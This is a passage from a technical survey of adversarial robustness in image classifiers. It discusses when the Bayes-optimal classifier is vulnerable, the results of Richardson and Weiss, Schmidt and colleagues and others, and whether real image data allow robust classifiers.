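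The larger networks could therefore have learned the more robust rule from the same training images, but they didn't. So neither the distribution nor a shortage of data can explain most of the growth in vulnerability with resolution. The remaining explanation is the networks and their training, perhaps because the networks' gradients grow with input size. The vulnerability already present at 64 × 64 could still come from the data.

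## When the best possible classifier is itself vulnerable

Attacking the Bayes-optimal classifier is the most direct way to find out how much vulnerability comes from the data, because this classifier has no training flaws and no shortage of examples. Computing it requires knowing the data's density, which is unknown for photographs, so Richardson and Weiss used artificial faces and digits drawn from fitted density models. They also proved which kinds of classes make the optimal classifier robust or fragile.

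### Classes that vary equally

In the simplest case, each class is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation in every direction, and the two classes differ only in their means. The optimal classifier picks the class with the nearer mean, so its boundary is a flat surface halfway between the means. If the standard deviation is small compared with the distance between the means, almost every input is about half that distance from the boundary.

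The number of dimensions doesn't affect how far inputs are from the boundary. With 3,072 pixel values of standard deviation 0.1 and class means 1 apart, a typical input is 5.5 from its own mean, but nearly all of this scatter is in directions that don't affect the answer. Along the line between the means, 95% of inputs are between 0.3 and 0.7 from the boundary. This is consistent with the concentration theorems because the optimal rule misclassifies only about 3 inputs in ten million, and errors that rare can be five standard deviations from a typical input.

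In this case, accuracy and robustness also don't conflict. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) proves that the boundary that minimizes ordinary error also minimizes robust error, as long as the ℓ2 budget is less than half the distance between the means. With a larger budget, no classifier has a lower robust error than guessing.

Images vary much more in some directions than in others, so Richardson and Weiss extended the result to the mixtures of factor analyzers (MFA) described earlier. Each component is in effect a flat sheet through its mean image $\mu$, spanned by its patterns (the columns of $A$) and thickened by pixel noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The log density of one component is

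$$\log p(x) = -\min_z\left[\frac{\|x-\mu-Az\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac12\|z\|^2\right] - \tfrac12\log\det\!\left(I+\frac{A^\top A}{\sigma^2}\right) + \text{constant}.$$

Suppose each class is one such component, σ is the same for both, and both vary by the same amounts along their own patterns (the matrices have equal singular values). The determinant terms then cancel when the optimal rule compares the classes. As σ shrinks, the squared distance to the sheet outweighs everything else, and the rule assigns the input to the class whose sheet is nearer. A perturbation of length δ changes the distance to either sheet by at most δ. If the sheets are at least $d$ apart, no perturbation shorter than $d/2$ can change the class assigned to an input on its own sheet.

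The proof for full mixtures also assumes that the components within a class are well separated, and that a perturbation shorter than $d/2$ doesn't move an input from one component of a class to another. Separation is more likely in high dimensions. Two lines in a plane usually cross, so $d$ is zero and the guarantee covers no perturbations, but two ten-dimensional sheets in a space of thousands of dimensions generally don't meet.

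### Classes that vary unequally

The optimal classifier becomes fragile when one class varies far less than the other in some direction. Consider two equally common classes of a single measurement, both centred at 0. The narrow class has standard deviation 0.01 and the wide class has standard deviation 1. The optimal boundary is where the densities are equal:

$$\frac{1}{0.01}\,e^{-x^2/(2\cdot 0.01^2)} = e^{-x^2/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \pm\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 100}{0.01^{-2}-1}} \approx \pm 0.030.$$

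The rule classifies inputs between these points as "narrow" and inputs outside them as "wide". It misclassifies 0.24% of the narrow class and 2.4% of the wide class, an average of 1.3%, and no other rule has a lower error. But narrow-class inputs are on average only 0.022 from the boundary. An attacker who can move an input by up to 0.1 can cause the rule to misclassify every narrow-class input it had classified correctly. About 10% of the wide class is also misclassified or vulnerable, so the robust error is 55%.

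If the narrow class were ten times narrower, the ordinary error would fall to about 0.16% and the boundary would move in to ±0.0037, so the optimal rule would be both more accurate and more fragile.

The classes don't have to share a mean. If the wide class is centred at 5, the boundary on that side moves only to 0.058, although the optimal rule now makes about one error in ten million. The narrow density falls so steeply that a tiny step from its centre makes the wide class more likely, even though the two centres are five units apart.

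Richardson and Weiss proved the general result for Gaussian classes in any number of dimensions, and extended it to mixtures. As one class's standard deviation in the direction where it varies least becomes small relative to the other class's in that direction, almost every input from the narrow class ends up arbitrarily close to the optimal boundary. High dimension is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the optimal classifier to be vulnerable.

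The optimal classifier can be vulnerable even when the data isn't Gaussian. Richardson and Weiss also considered inputs whose features take a limited number of values, as pixels do. Suppose one pixel is almost always exactly black in one class, while the other class gives some probability to every possible image. Raising that pixel by one brightness step can then change the optimal classifier's answer.

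The optimal rule arguably isn't making a mistake in these examples. In the first, after an input from the narrow class has moved from 0 to 0.05, the wide class is about 2,700 times as probable. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses the perturbed input's own true label to decide whether the classifier is wrong, so it finds no adversarial examples for a Bayes-optimal classifier if the data fill the whole input space. For images, though, people would say that a smiling face with one slightly brighter pixel is still smiling, whatever the distribution implies, and benchmarks also keep the original label.

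### A robust rule can exist beside a fragile optimum

Even when the Bayes-optimal classifier is fragile, other accurate classifiers may be robust. The Bayes-optimal rule minimises only ordinary error, so the smallest gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of robustness. How much of the vulnerability is due to the data depends on $R^*$, the lowest robust error of any rule.

Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, gives a formula for the rule that attains $R^*$ when two Gaussian classes have equal means and unequal variances. It also answers "narrow" between two points $-b$ and $b$, but chooses them so that

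$$p_{\text{narrow}}(b-\varepsilon) = p_{\text{wide}}(b+\varepsilon),$$

where each density includes the prior. Moving the boundary slightly outwards protects narrow inputs that start at $b-\varepsilon$ and exposes wide inputs that start at $b+\varepsilon$, and at the best boundary the gain equals the loss. In the worked example with a budget of 0.1, this puts the boundary at ±0.130:

| Rule | Boundary | Ordinary error | Robust error at 0.1 |
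|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest ordinary error | ±0.030 | 1.3% | 55% |
| Lowest robust error | ±0.130 | 5.2% | 9% |

So no classifier can have a robust error below 9% in this case, and the other 46 points come from choosing the classifier with the lowest ordinary error. Choosing the most robust classifier instead raises ordinary error fourfold.

When the wide class is centred at 5, robustness requires almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A rule that labels everything below 1 "narrow" has an ordinary error of 0.0016%. Against perturbations of up to 0.5, its error is about 0.012%, while the Bayes-optimal rule fails on the entire narrow class. A benchmark with 10,000 test images couldn't detect the difference in their ordinary accuracy.

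The optimal classifier can also be vulnerable when both classes have the same variances, if the variance in some direction is small. Suppose that two Gaussian classes share standard deviations of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and that their means differ by 6 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Measured in standard deviations, the second difference is larger, so the optimal classifier relies mainly on it. It makes about 3 errors in a billion, but its boundary is only 0.068 from the means, and perturbations of size 0.1 fool it on over 99% of inputs. A classifier that uses only the first direction has an ordinary error of 0.13% and a robust error of 0.19%. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) constructs a similar high-dimensional family, where the robust error of the optimal classifier approaches one half while a classifier that first projects the data onto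 fewer dimensions stays robust. Besides equal variances between classes, the robustness theorems of Richardson and Weiss require variances that are equal in all directions, or sheets that stay well apart.

Even a classifier with the lowest possible robust error can lose accuracy unnecessarily. Frank describes inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, where the positive label has probability 1/4 below 0 and 3/4 above it. At a perturbation budget of 0.2, every threshold between −0.2 and 0.2 has a robust error of 40%, the lowest possible. But the ordinary error is 25% for a threshold at 0 and 30% for a threshold at 0.2. A training method that minimized only robust error would not favor the threshold at 0 over the one at 0.2.

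### Faces and digits with a known density

Richardson and Weiss started from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. They split the photographs by one attribute at a time and fitted an MFA to each half, with one component per thousand images and ten patterns per component. They did the same for pairs of handwritten digits, with 25 components per digit and six patterns per component. Sampling from these models gave 12 face datasets and 3 digit datasets, each in a symmetric and an asymmetric version. The optimal classifier for the sampled images compares the two MFA densities.

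For the symmetric version, they set the pixel noise of every component to a standard deviation of 0.01. For the asymmetric version, they added one component to each class with a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel. They centred it on the average image of the whole dataset, shifted opposite ways for the two classes along a direction in which the images vary little. A clean face therefore belongs to a narrow component of its own class, while the other class's wide component covers the space around that face.

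The asymmetry made the optimal classifier much more fragile. For male and female faces, the average perturbation needed to change its answer had a Euclidean length of 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric one. The lengths were 3.1 and 0.8 for smiling, and 3.0 and 0.5 for the digits 0 and 6.

The digit result agrees with a rough calculation. If the digit components keep their pixel noise of 0.01, a typical 784-pixel digit is about 0.28 from its sheet. The wide components become more probable than the digit's own component once this distance grows about 2.8-fold, which requires a perturbation of length 0.5. A small shift along the low-variance direction then determines which of the two wide components is more probable.

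The same calculation suggests that this fragility is avoidable. The noisy images are typically at a distance of about 14 from the digits, so a classifier could ignore the noisy components whenever an image is within, say, 5 of a digit sheet, and lose almost no accuracy. It would label digits as the optimal classifier does in the symmetric case, and an attacker would again need a perturbation of about 3. The asymmetric datasets therefore show that the most accurate classifier can be fragile on realistic-looking images, but not that every accurate classifier must be.

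In the symmetric datasets, the optimal rule is both accurate and robust, so it can serve as a standard for trained classifiers. Richardson and Weiss trained a convolutional network (CNN) and two support vector machines (SVMs) on samples from them. The linear SVM has a flat boundary. The RBF SVM can have a curved one, because it compares a new image with stored training images and gives nearby ones more weight. These are the average lengths, over all test images, of the perturbations that attacks on each classifier produced:

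| Symmetric dataset | Optimal | CNN | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

On these three face datasets, the perturbations that fooled the CNN were about a quarter as long as those that fooled the optimal classifier. The CNN's accuracy on unperturbed images was nearly perfect, so its vulnerability wasn't due to a failure to learn the task. On digits the gap was much smaller. The CNN's average perturbation lengths there exceed 1.5, the ℓ2 budget for MNIST in the concentration measurements described earlier, so "vulnerable" is a relative term in these comparisons. An average length also doesn't give the robust accuracy at any particular budget.

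Richardson and Weiss couldn't close the gap with the million-image training runs or with much deeper and wider CNNs. A shortage of examples therefore probably doesn't explain the gap on these datasets, especially as the RBF SVM was far more robust when trained on the same images.

They also tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network for changing its output close to a training image. A parameter sets the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Only one of the settings they tried produced a robust CNN, and that CNN was significantly less accurate than the optimal classifier or the RBF SVM. Unlike in the worked example with unequal variances, the distribution can't account for this loss of accuracy, because the optimal classifier labels practically every face correctly and still withstands large perturbations. The loss must come from the network or the training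 method.

The experiment is also relevant to the low-density explanation. All of its adversarial images lie off the sheets, so they have low density under an exactly known distribution. The CNN misclassifies them, but the optimal classifier correctly labels the same kind of small off-sheet perturbation, because it only has to compare the image's density under each class.

### From modelled faces to photographs

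Richardson and Weiss conclude that, at least in some situations, adversarial examples are a failure of current learning methods. Their evidence is strong on the symmetric datasets. Whether the conclusion extends to photographs depends on how closely those datasets resemble photographs in the ways that affect robustness.

The most important difference is that Richardson and Weiss imposed the symmetry. The fitted models had their own noise variances, and the symmetric versions replace all of them with one small value. But according to the theorems, the optimal classifier's robustness depends on precisely these variances. The experiment therefore can't show whether real classes have strongly unequal variances, and Richardson and Weiss acknowledge that real data may contain such asymmetries.

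The symmetric tasks are also easier than the real ones. The optimal classifier had 100% accuracy on all 15 datasets, and the CNN had at least 98%. On real photographs, a CNN trained to recognise smiling reached about 88%. Some real faces are between smiling and not smiling, or have doubtful labels, and even an ideal classifier's boundary would pass close to them. Sampling from two well-separated models removes most of these cases.

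To check how realistic the samples are, Richardson and Weiss trained CNNs on them and tested the CNNs on real photographs. These CNNs were on average 5 points less accurate than CNNs trained on real photographs, for example 85.6% instead of 89.5% for smiling, and 91.7% instead of 98.4% for eyeglasses. The models that generated the samples evidently capture most of the coarse structure that identifies these attributes. But the samples are blurred, and the test provides little information about the fine texture they lack. Small perturbations of a photograph might exploit that texture, whose variance could differ greatly between classes.

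The baseline CNN was a small reference network from a library for testing attacks, and the larger CNNs had the same basic design. Modern architectures might do better or worse on the same data.

An attack finds one perturbation that works, but a shorter one may exist, so the measured distance may be too large. For the optimal classifier, the theorem provides an independent check, because a perturbation needs to be only about half as long as the distance from a face to the nearest sheet of the other class. In the symmetric male and female dataset, that distance averaged 6.2, so the perturbations should average about 3.1. The attack's averaged 3.3.

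No such check exists for the RBF SVM. Richardson and Weiss attacked it by taking fixed-size steps along the gradient, and confirmed some of their results with the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack. On the eyeglasses dataset, the attack failed to change the SVM's answer on 22% of the images. The SVM may be even more robust on those images than the average perturbation length suggests, or the attack may have got stuck. This uncertainty doesn't affect the finding that the CNN is vulnerable, since a better attack could only make the CNN look worse. But the claim that ordinary training data are enough to learn a robust classifier depends on the SVM being robust.

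Richardson and Weiss then trained the same kinds of classifier on real images, using five CelebA attributes and ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Fooling the RBF SVM again took the largest perturbations, and fooling the linear SVM took the smallest. On the faces, the RBF SVM was nearly as accurate as the CNN for some attributes (93.7% against 94.0% for bangs) and less accurate for others (89.7% against 94.7% for male and female). On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was on average about 7% lower than the CNN's.

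This lower accuracy weakens the comparison, because a classifier can gain robustness by giving up accuracy. For example, a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust. Low accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness, however, as the linear SVM was both the least accurate classifier on CIFAR-10 and the most fragile. The real-image tests show that robustness varies greatly between classifiers trained on the same photographs, but no classifier tested was both robust and as accurate as the CNN on CIFAR-10.

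There seems to be no independent replication of the MFA experiment, five years after Richardson and Weiss published it in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The closest follow-up comes from the same laboratory. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, studied a classifier that copies the label of the closest training image. If the closest training image of the wrong class is more than δ further away than the closest one of the right class, no perturbation shorter than δ/2 can change the answer. They could also calculate its robust accuracy exactly, which removes the doubt about weak attacks. These are the average results for all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes:

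| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Robust, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Robust, ℓ2 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 75.1% | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| Ordinary network | 86.0% | 32.5% | 13.5% |
| Adversarially trained network (TRADES, tuned for each pair) | 92.7% | 73.4% | 27.9% |

The nearest-neighbour rule is much more robust than the ordinary network, with no special training. This supports the earlier finding that simple distance-based rules resist small perturbations better than CNNs do. But the nearest-neighbour rule misclassifies a quarter of the images even with only two classes, and Hagai and Weiss don't recommend it for image classification.

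The network figures are also puzzling because the adversarially trained network is more accurate than the ordinary one, whereas adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy. The ordinary network was probably poorly trained. The adversarially trained network beats the nearest-neighbour rule in both ordinary accuracy and robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, the kind it trained on. It does worse only against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 1.74. That budget is more than three times the usual 0.5 and allows an attacker to change three pixel values across their full range, yet Hagai and Weiss call these perturbations only slightly different from those in training.

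Their theory assumes that some minimum distance separates the two classes. If so, the nearest-neighbour rule's robust accuracy approaches 100% as the number of training images grows, for budgets up to half that distance. Hagai and Weiss think the assumption is reasonable because researchers choose budgets too small to change an image's true class. If it holds for photographs, $R^*$ is close to zero, but reaching that level could take an extremely large number of images.

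### Exact ordinary error, unknown robust error

MFA models are crude, and flows describe images better. In *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) found a way to compute the exact error of the optimal classifier for images generated by a flow. They trained Glow so that each class corresponds to a Gaussian in its latent space, with a separate mean for each class and a shared covariance. The flow is an invertible change of coordinates, so the lowest possible error is the same for the images as for the Gaussians.

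With two equally common classes, that error has a simple formula:

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\tfrac12\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\mu_1-\mu_2)\big\|\right),$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the means, $\Sigma$ is the shared covariance, and $\Phi$ is the normal probability function used earlier. For more classes, Theisen and colleagues computed it by numerical integration. They could also set the difficulty of the task by multiplying the covariance by a factor $\tau^2$. A larger τ makes the Gaussians overlap more and raises the optimal error.

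They used this to generate versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) with known optimal errors, and trained standard networks on 60,000 images from each. The networks came close to the optimal error on easy tasks but were clearly above it on hard ones. Even a Wide-ResNet, the strongest of the four architectures they compared, had an error substantially above the optimum on the generated clothing images at the original setting, τ = 1.

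The error is exact for the flow's images, but it may be wrong for the real ones. Theisen and colleagues compared it with the lowest error that anyone had reported on the real images at the time:

| Dataset | Optimal error for the flow's images | Lowest reported error on real images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.76% | 0.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.46% | 0.30% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.36% | 3.09% |
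| CIFAR-100 | 4.59% | 3.92% |

No classifier can have a lower expected error than the optimal classifier for the same distribution. If the flow model, Glow, had captured the real CIFAR-10 distribution, a classifier could not reach 0.3% error on real images, apart from chance variation in the test set. The optimal error for the flow's images was higher than the best result on real images for 6 of the 11 datasets that Theisen and colleagues tested. They suspect that Glow had too few training images for CIFAR-10, and they note that there is no obvious way to tell how far such an estimate is from the truth. The estimates may still be useful for ranking datasets by difficulty, since their order mostly agreed with that of the best real results.

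Even a correct value would not give the lowest robust error, because an invertible map changes the distances between images. For example, the first section's two classes, centred at −2 and +2 with standard deviation 1, have an optimal error of 2.3% and a robust error of 6.7% at a budget of 0.5. Dividing every measurement by ten leaves the optimal error at 2.3% but puts the means only 0.4 apart. The same budget is then more than half the distance between the means, so no rule can have a robust error below 50%.

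A flow is a much more complicated change of coordinates, which stretches some regions and squeezes others. In the latent space of Theisen and colleagues' model, the boundary between two classes is flat and easy to compute. But the attacker's changes are limited in pixel space, and a small ball around an image there becomes an irregular shape in the latent space. So two flows with the same optimal error can have very different robust errors. Finding the optimal classifier's robust error would require searching around each image in pixel space, and finding $R^*$ would also require searching over all possible classifiers.

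The optimal error on inputs with random noise added is a lower limit on robust error, provided the noise stays within the attacker's budget. An attacker could add the same noise, so a classifier's robust error is at least its error on the noisy inputs, which is at least the optimal error for the noisy distribution. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, build on this idea to put an upper limit on certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which a proof rules out every successful perturbation. They estimate that it can't exceed 67.49% on CIFAR-10, where the best certified result in 2023 was 62.84%.

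Their limit is probably too low. It applies to every classifier, and certified results on CIFAR-10 normally use budgets no larger than 8/255. At that budget, the leading adversarially trained network kept 73.71% accuracy under strong attacks, so its true robust accuracy exceeds the limit unless the attacks missed errors on more than 6% of the images. Blurring alone can't justify such a strict limit either. The ResNet that Song and colleagues tested labelled 87.3% of images correctly under random noise of up to 8 brightness steps, so the optimal error for the noisy images is at most about 13%.

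## Whether real images allow a robust classifier, and how much data it takes

The density of photographs is unknown, so we can't compute $R^*$, the lowest robust error any classifier could reach on them. If the classes are badly entangled, $R^*$ is large and no classifier can be both accurate and robust. If $R^*$ is small, a robust classifier exists, but finding it may still take more labelled images than anyone has, which would make $R_n$ large.

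### Distances between classes

If a cat picture and a dog picture differ by at most 2ε, an attacker with budget ε can turn both into the picture halfway between them, and any classifier is wrong about one of the two. To see whether this happens in practice, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the closest training image with a different label. These are the smallest distances they found:

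| Dataset | Attack budget | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

An attacker would have to change each of the two closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes by 27 brightness steps to make them identical, while the usual budget is 8. The house-number dataset and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the ImageNet classes, contain a few duplicates with conflicting labels and a few very noisy images, which Yang and colleagues excluded.

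Yang and colleagues also proved that if all possible images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier labels every image correctly after any perturbation smaller than $r$. This classifier gives each input the class of the nearest possible image. Such a perturbation leaves an image less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, because it started at least $2r$ from the others.

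Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, studied classes that do come close. Their bound comes from taking equally many images from two classes and pairing up as many conflicting images as possible, using each image only once. Every classifier makes at least one error per pair, so 100 pairs among 2,000 images of each class imply a robust error of at least 2.5%. They proved that some classifier attains the bound given by the best pairing. For classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ bound was almost always 0 for budgets below 0.5. At 0.5 it is 50%, because the attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey.

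Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extended the method to more than two classes. Checking pairs of images is then not enough, because with three images from different classes, each pair can share a perturbed copy even if no copy is common to all three. In that case, a classifier that picks at random between the two possible classes in each overlap is right half the time on each image. If all three share a copy, no classifier can be right on more than a third of them on average.

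For all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the lowest possible robust error on the training set was 0 at ℓ2 budgets of 1.0 and 2.0, which are two and four times the usual budget. The best certified classifiers had robust errors of 60% and 80% at these budgets. But an error of 0 here only requires fitting the training images, whereas certified classifiers are tested on new ones.

### Why a separated sample proves little

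In high dimensions, almost any sample is well separated. Suppose someone generates 50,000 CIFAR-10-sized images of uniform random noise and labels each by a coin flip. No classifier can beat 50% accuracy on new images, even without an attacker. The two closest images in the sample will typically be about 0.92 apart, over four times as far as the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes. A classifier can therefore be perfectly accurate and robust on this sample, but only by memorising the coin flips.

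The transport bounds have the same weakness. A large positive bound on a big sample would be evidence that $R^*$ is large, but a bound of 0 is compatible with any $R^*$. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* acknowledges that the bound for the true distribution may be positive even when the sample's bound is 0. It gets positive bounds by replacing each image with a small Gaussian cloud, but these bounds depend on the width chosen for the clouds.

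Yang and colleagues also concede that their measurements don't settle whether the classes are separated across the whole distribution. They argue that images close to another class must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. That seems right, but it doesn't provide a usable classifier. A test image can be far from every training image of the wrong class and even farther from those of its own class. This is why the nearest-neighbour rule in the previous section misclassified a quarter of CIFAR-10 images in two-class tasks.

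### Evidence from classifiers and from people

A classifier that stays accurate under attack on new images is much better evidence, because it can't have memorised them. Ding and colleagues rounded every MNIST pixel to black or white and trained a network whose robustness they could prove. Its ordinary test accuracy was 97.65% and its robust error was at most 3.00%, so $R^*$ is very low for these images. With the original grey levels, the same method could only guarantee a robust error of at most 37.70%.

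For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the top RobustBench model in April 2026 had a robust error of 26.29%. Unless the attacks missed many errors, $R^*$ is therefore at most about 26%, and the distance measurements do not rule out 0.

The main reason to think it is much closer to 0 is that people easily recognise adversarial images that often fool classifiers, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They object on these grounds to the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, which limits human vision as much as it limits networks.

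However, nobody has tested people with attacks as strong as those used on networks. Standard attacks follow the network's gradient, and nobody can compute a gradient for a person. Most of the altered images that people classify easily were optimised against a network. Networks also do fairly well on images optimised against a different network, as the transfer experiments of Szegedy and colleagues showed.

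People aren't completely immune to adversarial examples either. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) cites examples that fool both computer vision models and people who have limited time to look. This doesn't show that people would make the same errors with unlimited time.

Human vision is thus decent evidence that $R^*$ is low, though we can't get a number from it. It provides almost no evidence about $R_n$, since people learn from years of moving images, not from 50,000 labelled thumbnails.

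### Same content, different pixels

Even if classes of real images allow a robust classifier, the way the images are stored can affect robust accuracy much more than ordinary accuracy. When Ding and colleagues pushed CIFAR-10 pixels towards black or white, the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks nearly doubled, to almost 80%, as the first section described. But the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network fell only from 95.0% to 92.9% at their saturation level 16.

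Ding and colleagues found that brightening or darkening CIFAR-10 images barely changed ordinary accuracy but changed robust accuracy a lot, so two cameras could produce datasets with quite different robustness scores. They also used an edge detector to reduce the Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing to outlines. Ordinary accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, because the outlines contain less information, while the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

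Saturated images leave an attacker far fewer possible perturbations, because a pixel that is already black can't get any darker. To test whether this explains why saturated images are more robust, they let the attacker go beyond black and white, but robust accuracy hardly changed.

The saturation formula suggests a better explanation. It changes a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 to

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p},$$

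where $p$ is the saturation level and $p = 2$ leaves the image unchanged. At level 16, a pixel of brightness 127, just below the middle of the range, moves to 64, and one of brightness 128 moves to 191. With 8 brightness steps, an attacker can't push any pixel across the middle. A classifier could therefore round every pixel value to 0 or 1, which removes the perturbation completely, and pass the result to a network trained on rounded images. Ding and colleagues trained such a network, and its ordinary accuracy was 80.3%. The combination would have a guaranteed robust accuracy of 80.3% on the saturated images, slightly more than adversarial training achieved.

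On the original images, however, the RobustBench leader's robust accuracy is 30 points higher than that of the network Ding and colleagues trained, and not far below the result for saturated images. Most of the difference they found must therefore come from the difficulty of finding a robust classifier for the original images, rather than from the lack of one.

### Why robust learning can take more examples

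Schmidt and colleagues showed that learning a robust rule can take many more examples than learning an accurate one, even for simple data. Their first model has two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, where a typical coordinate of $\theta$ has size 1. Each coordinate has noise of standard deviation $\sigma = c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$.

A simple learning method flips the sign of the examples from the second class and averages all $n$ examples. The average $w$ equals $\theta$ plus an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in each coordinate. The classifier predicts the class from the sign of $w \cdot x$. For a new input from the first class, $w \cdot x$ averages about $d$, and with a single training example its standard deviation is about $\sigma^2\sqrt{d} = c^2 d$. Both grow in proportion to $d$, so if $c$ is small, one example is enough for a low error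 in any dimension.

An ℓ∞ attacker can lower the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, as in the linear classifier of the first section. When the errors in $w$ are larger than $\theta$ itself, the attack cancels the signal if

$$0.8\,\varepsilon\, d\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \;\geq\; d, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n \;\leq\; 0.64\,c^2\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

The number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows with $\sqrt{d}$, although one is always enough for ordinary accuracy. The errors in $w$ have random signs, so they mostly cancel in the score of an ordinary input, but an attacker can match the sign of every error to make them add up.

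For example, let $c = 0.5$, let every coordinate of $\theta$ be 1 or −1, and let the budget be 0.5. At CIFAR-10 size, a classifier learned from one example has an ordinary error below 0.01% and a robust error of about 98%. Seven examples bring the robust error below 1%. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, getting the robust error below 1% takes about 27 examples, while one is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

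A better learning method can't avoid the problem. Schmidt and colleagues drew $\theta$ at random and considered what can be inferred about it from $n$ examples. Given those examples, new inputs from the two classes follow Gaussians centred at a point $z$ and at $-z$. If no coordinate of $z$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the attacker can subtract $z$ from every input of the first class and add it to every input of the second. The two classes then have the same distribution, so every classifier is wrong half the time. This happens whenever $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal later derived the exact lowest error for each $n$, which closes the remaining logarithmic gap.

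The attacker in this proof doesn't need to know the classifier or even $\theta$, since the training examples determine $z$. The same perturbation fools every classifier trained on those examples, so the model also reproduces the transfer of adversarial examples between classifiers. A robust classifier exists, because someone who knew $\theta$ could set $w = \theta$. $R^*$ is therefore close to 0, while $R_n$ stays close to one half until the sample is large enough.

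### When a threshold removes the gap

In the second model of Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is either 1 or −1. The two classes have exactly opposite typical patterns, and each coordinate of an input matches its class's pattern with probability $1/2 + \tau$, where τ is small. If τ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$, one example is again enough for ordinary accuracy. A linear classifier needs many more to be robust, about $\varepsilon^2 d/\log d$. When the perturbation budget ε is comparable to τ, this is roughly $\sqrt{d}$ examples, as in the Gaussian model.

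But a classifier that first replaces each coordinate with its sign needs only one training example, as long as the attacker can change each coordinate by less than 1. Even a change of 0.99 only moves a coordinate from 1 to 0.01, which is still positive, so taking signs recovers the original input. Rounding worked on the saturated CIFAR-10 images for the same reason.

MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, so under the model, a threshold should help there. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a network with a fixed thresholding layer and needed significantly fewer training images for the same robust accuracy. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, this layer gave close to the best robustness at the time, even without adversarial training. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels span the full range of values.

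Schmidt and colleagues note that the original MNIST network could have learned such thresholds itself. A given network can therefore need many more examples than the task requires, and experiments with one type of network only measure how many that type needs.

### More images in practice

CIFAR-10 appears to fit the Gaussian model well. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network adversarially until it classified nearly all training images correctly under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was 47%. Ding and colleagues' network had 90.3% robust accuracy on training images and 43.2% on test images. Schmidt and colleagues also varied the amount of training data for house numbers, where they had more than 600,000 images, and found that ordinary accuracy levelled off long before robust accuracy did. They suggested that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network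 robustly.

Researchers have since enlarged the training set with images from diffusion models. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compare adversarially trained networks with different numbers of synthetic images. These are some of the results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Synthetic images | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
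|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wide ResNet 34-10 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| 20 million | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | Wide ResNet 70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer | 94.35% | 71.31% |

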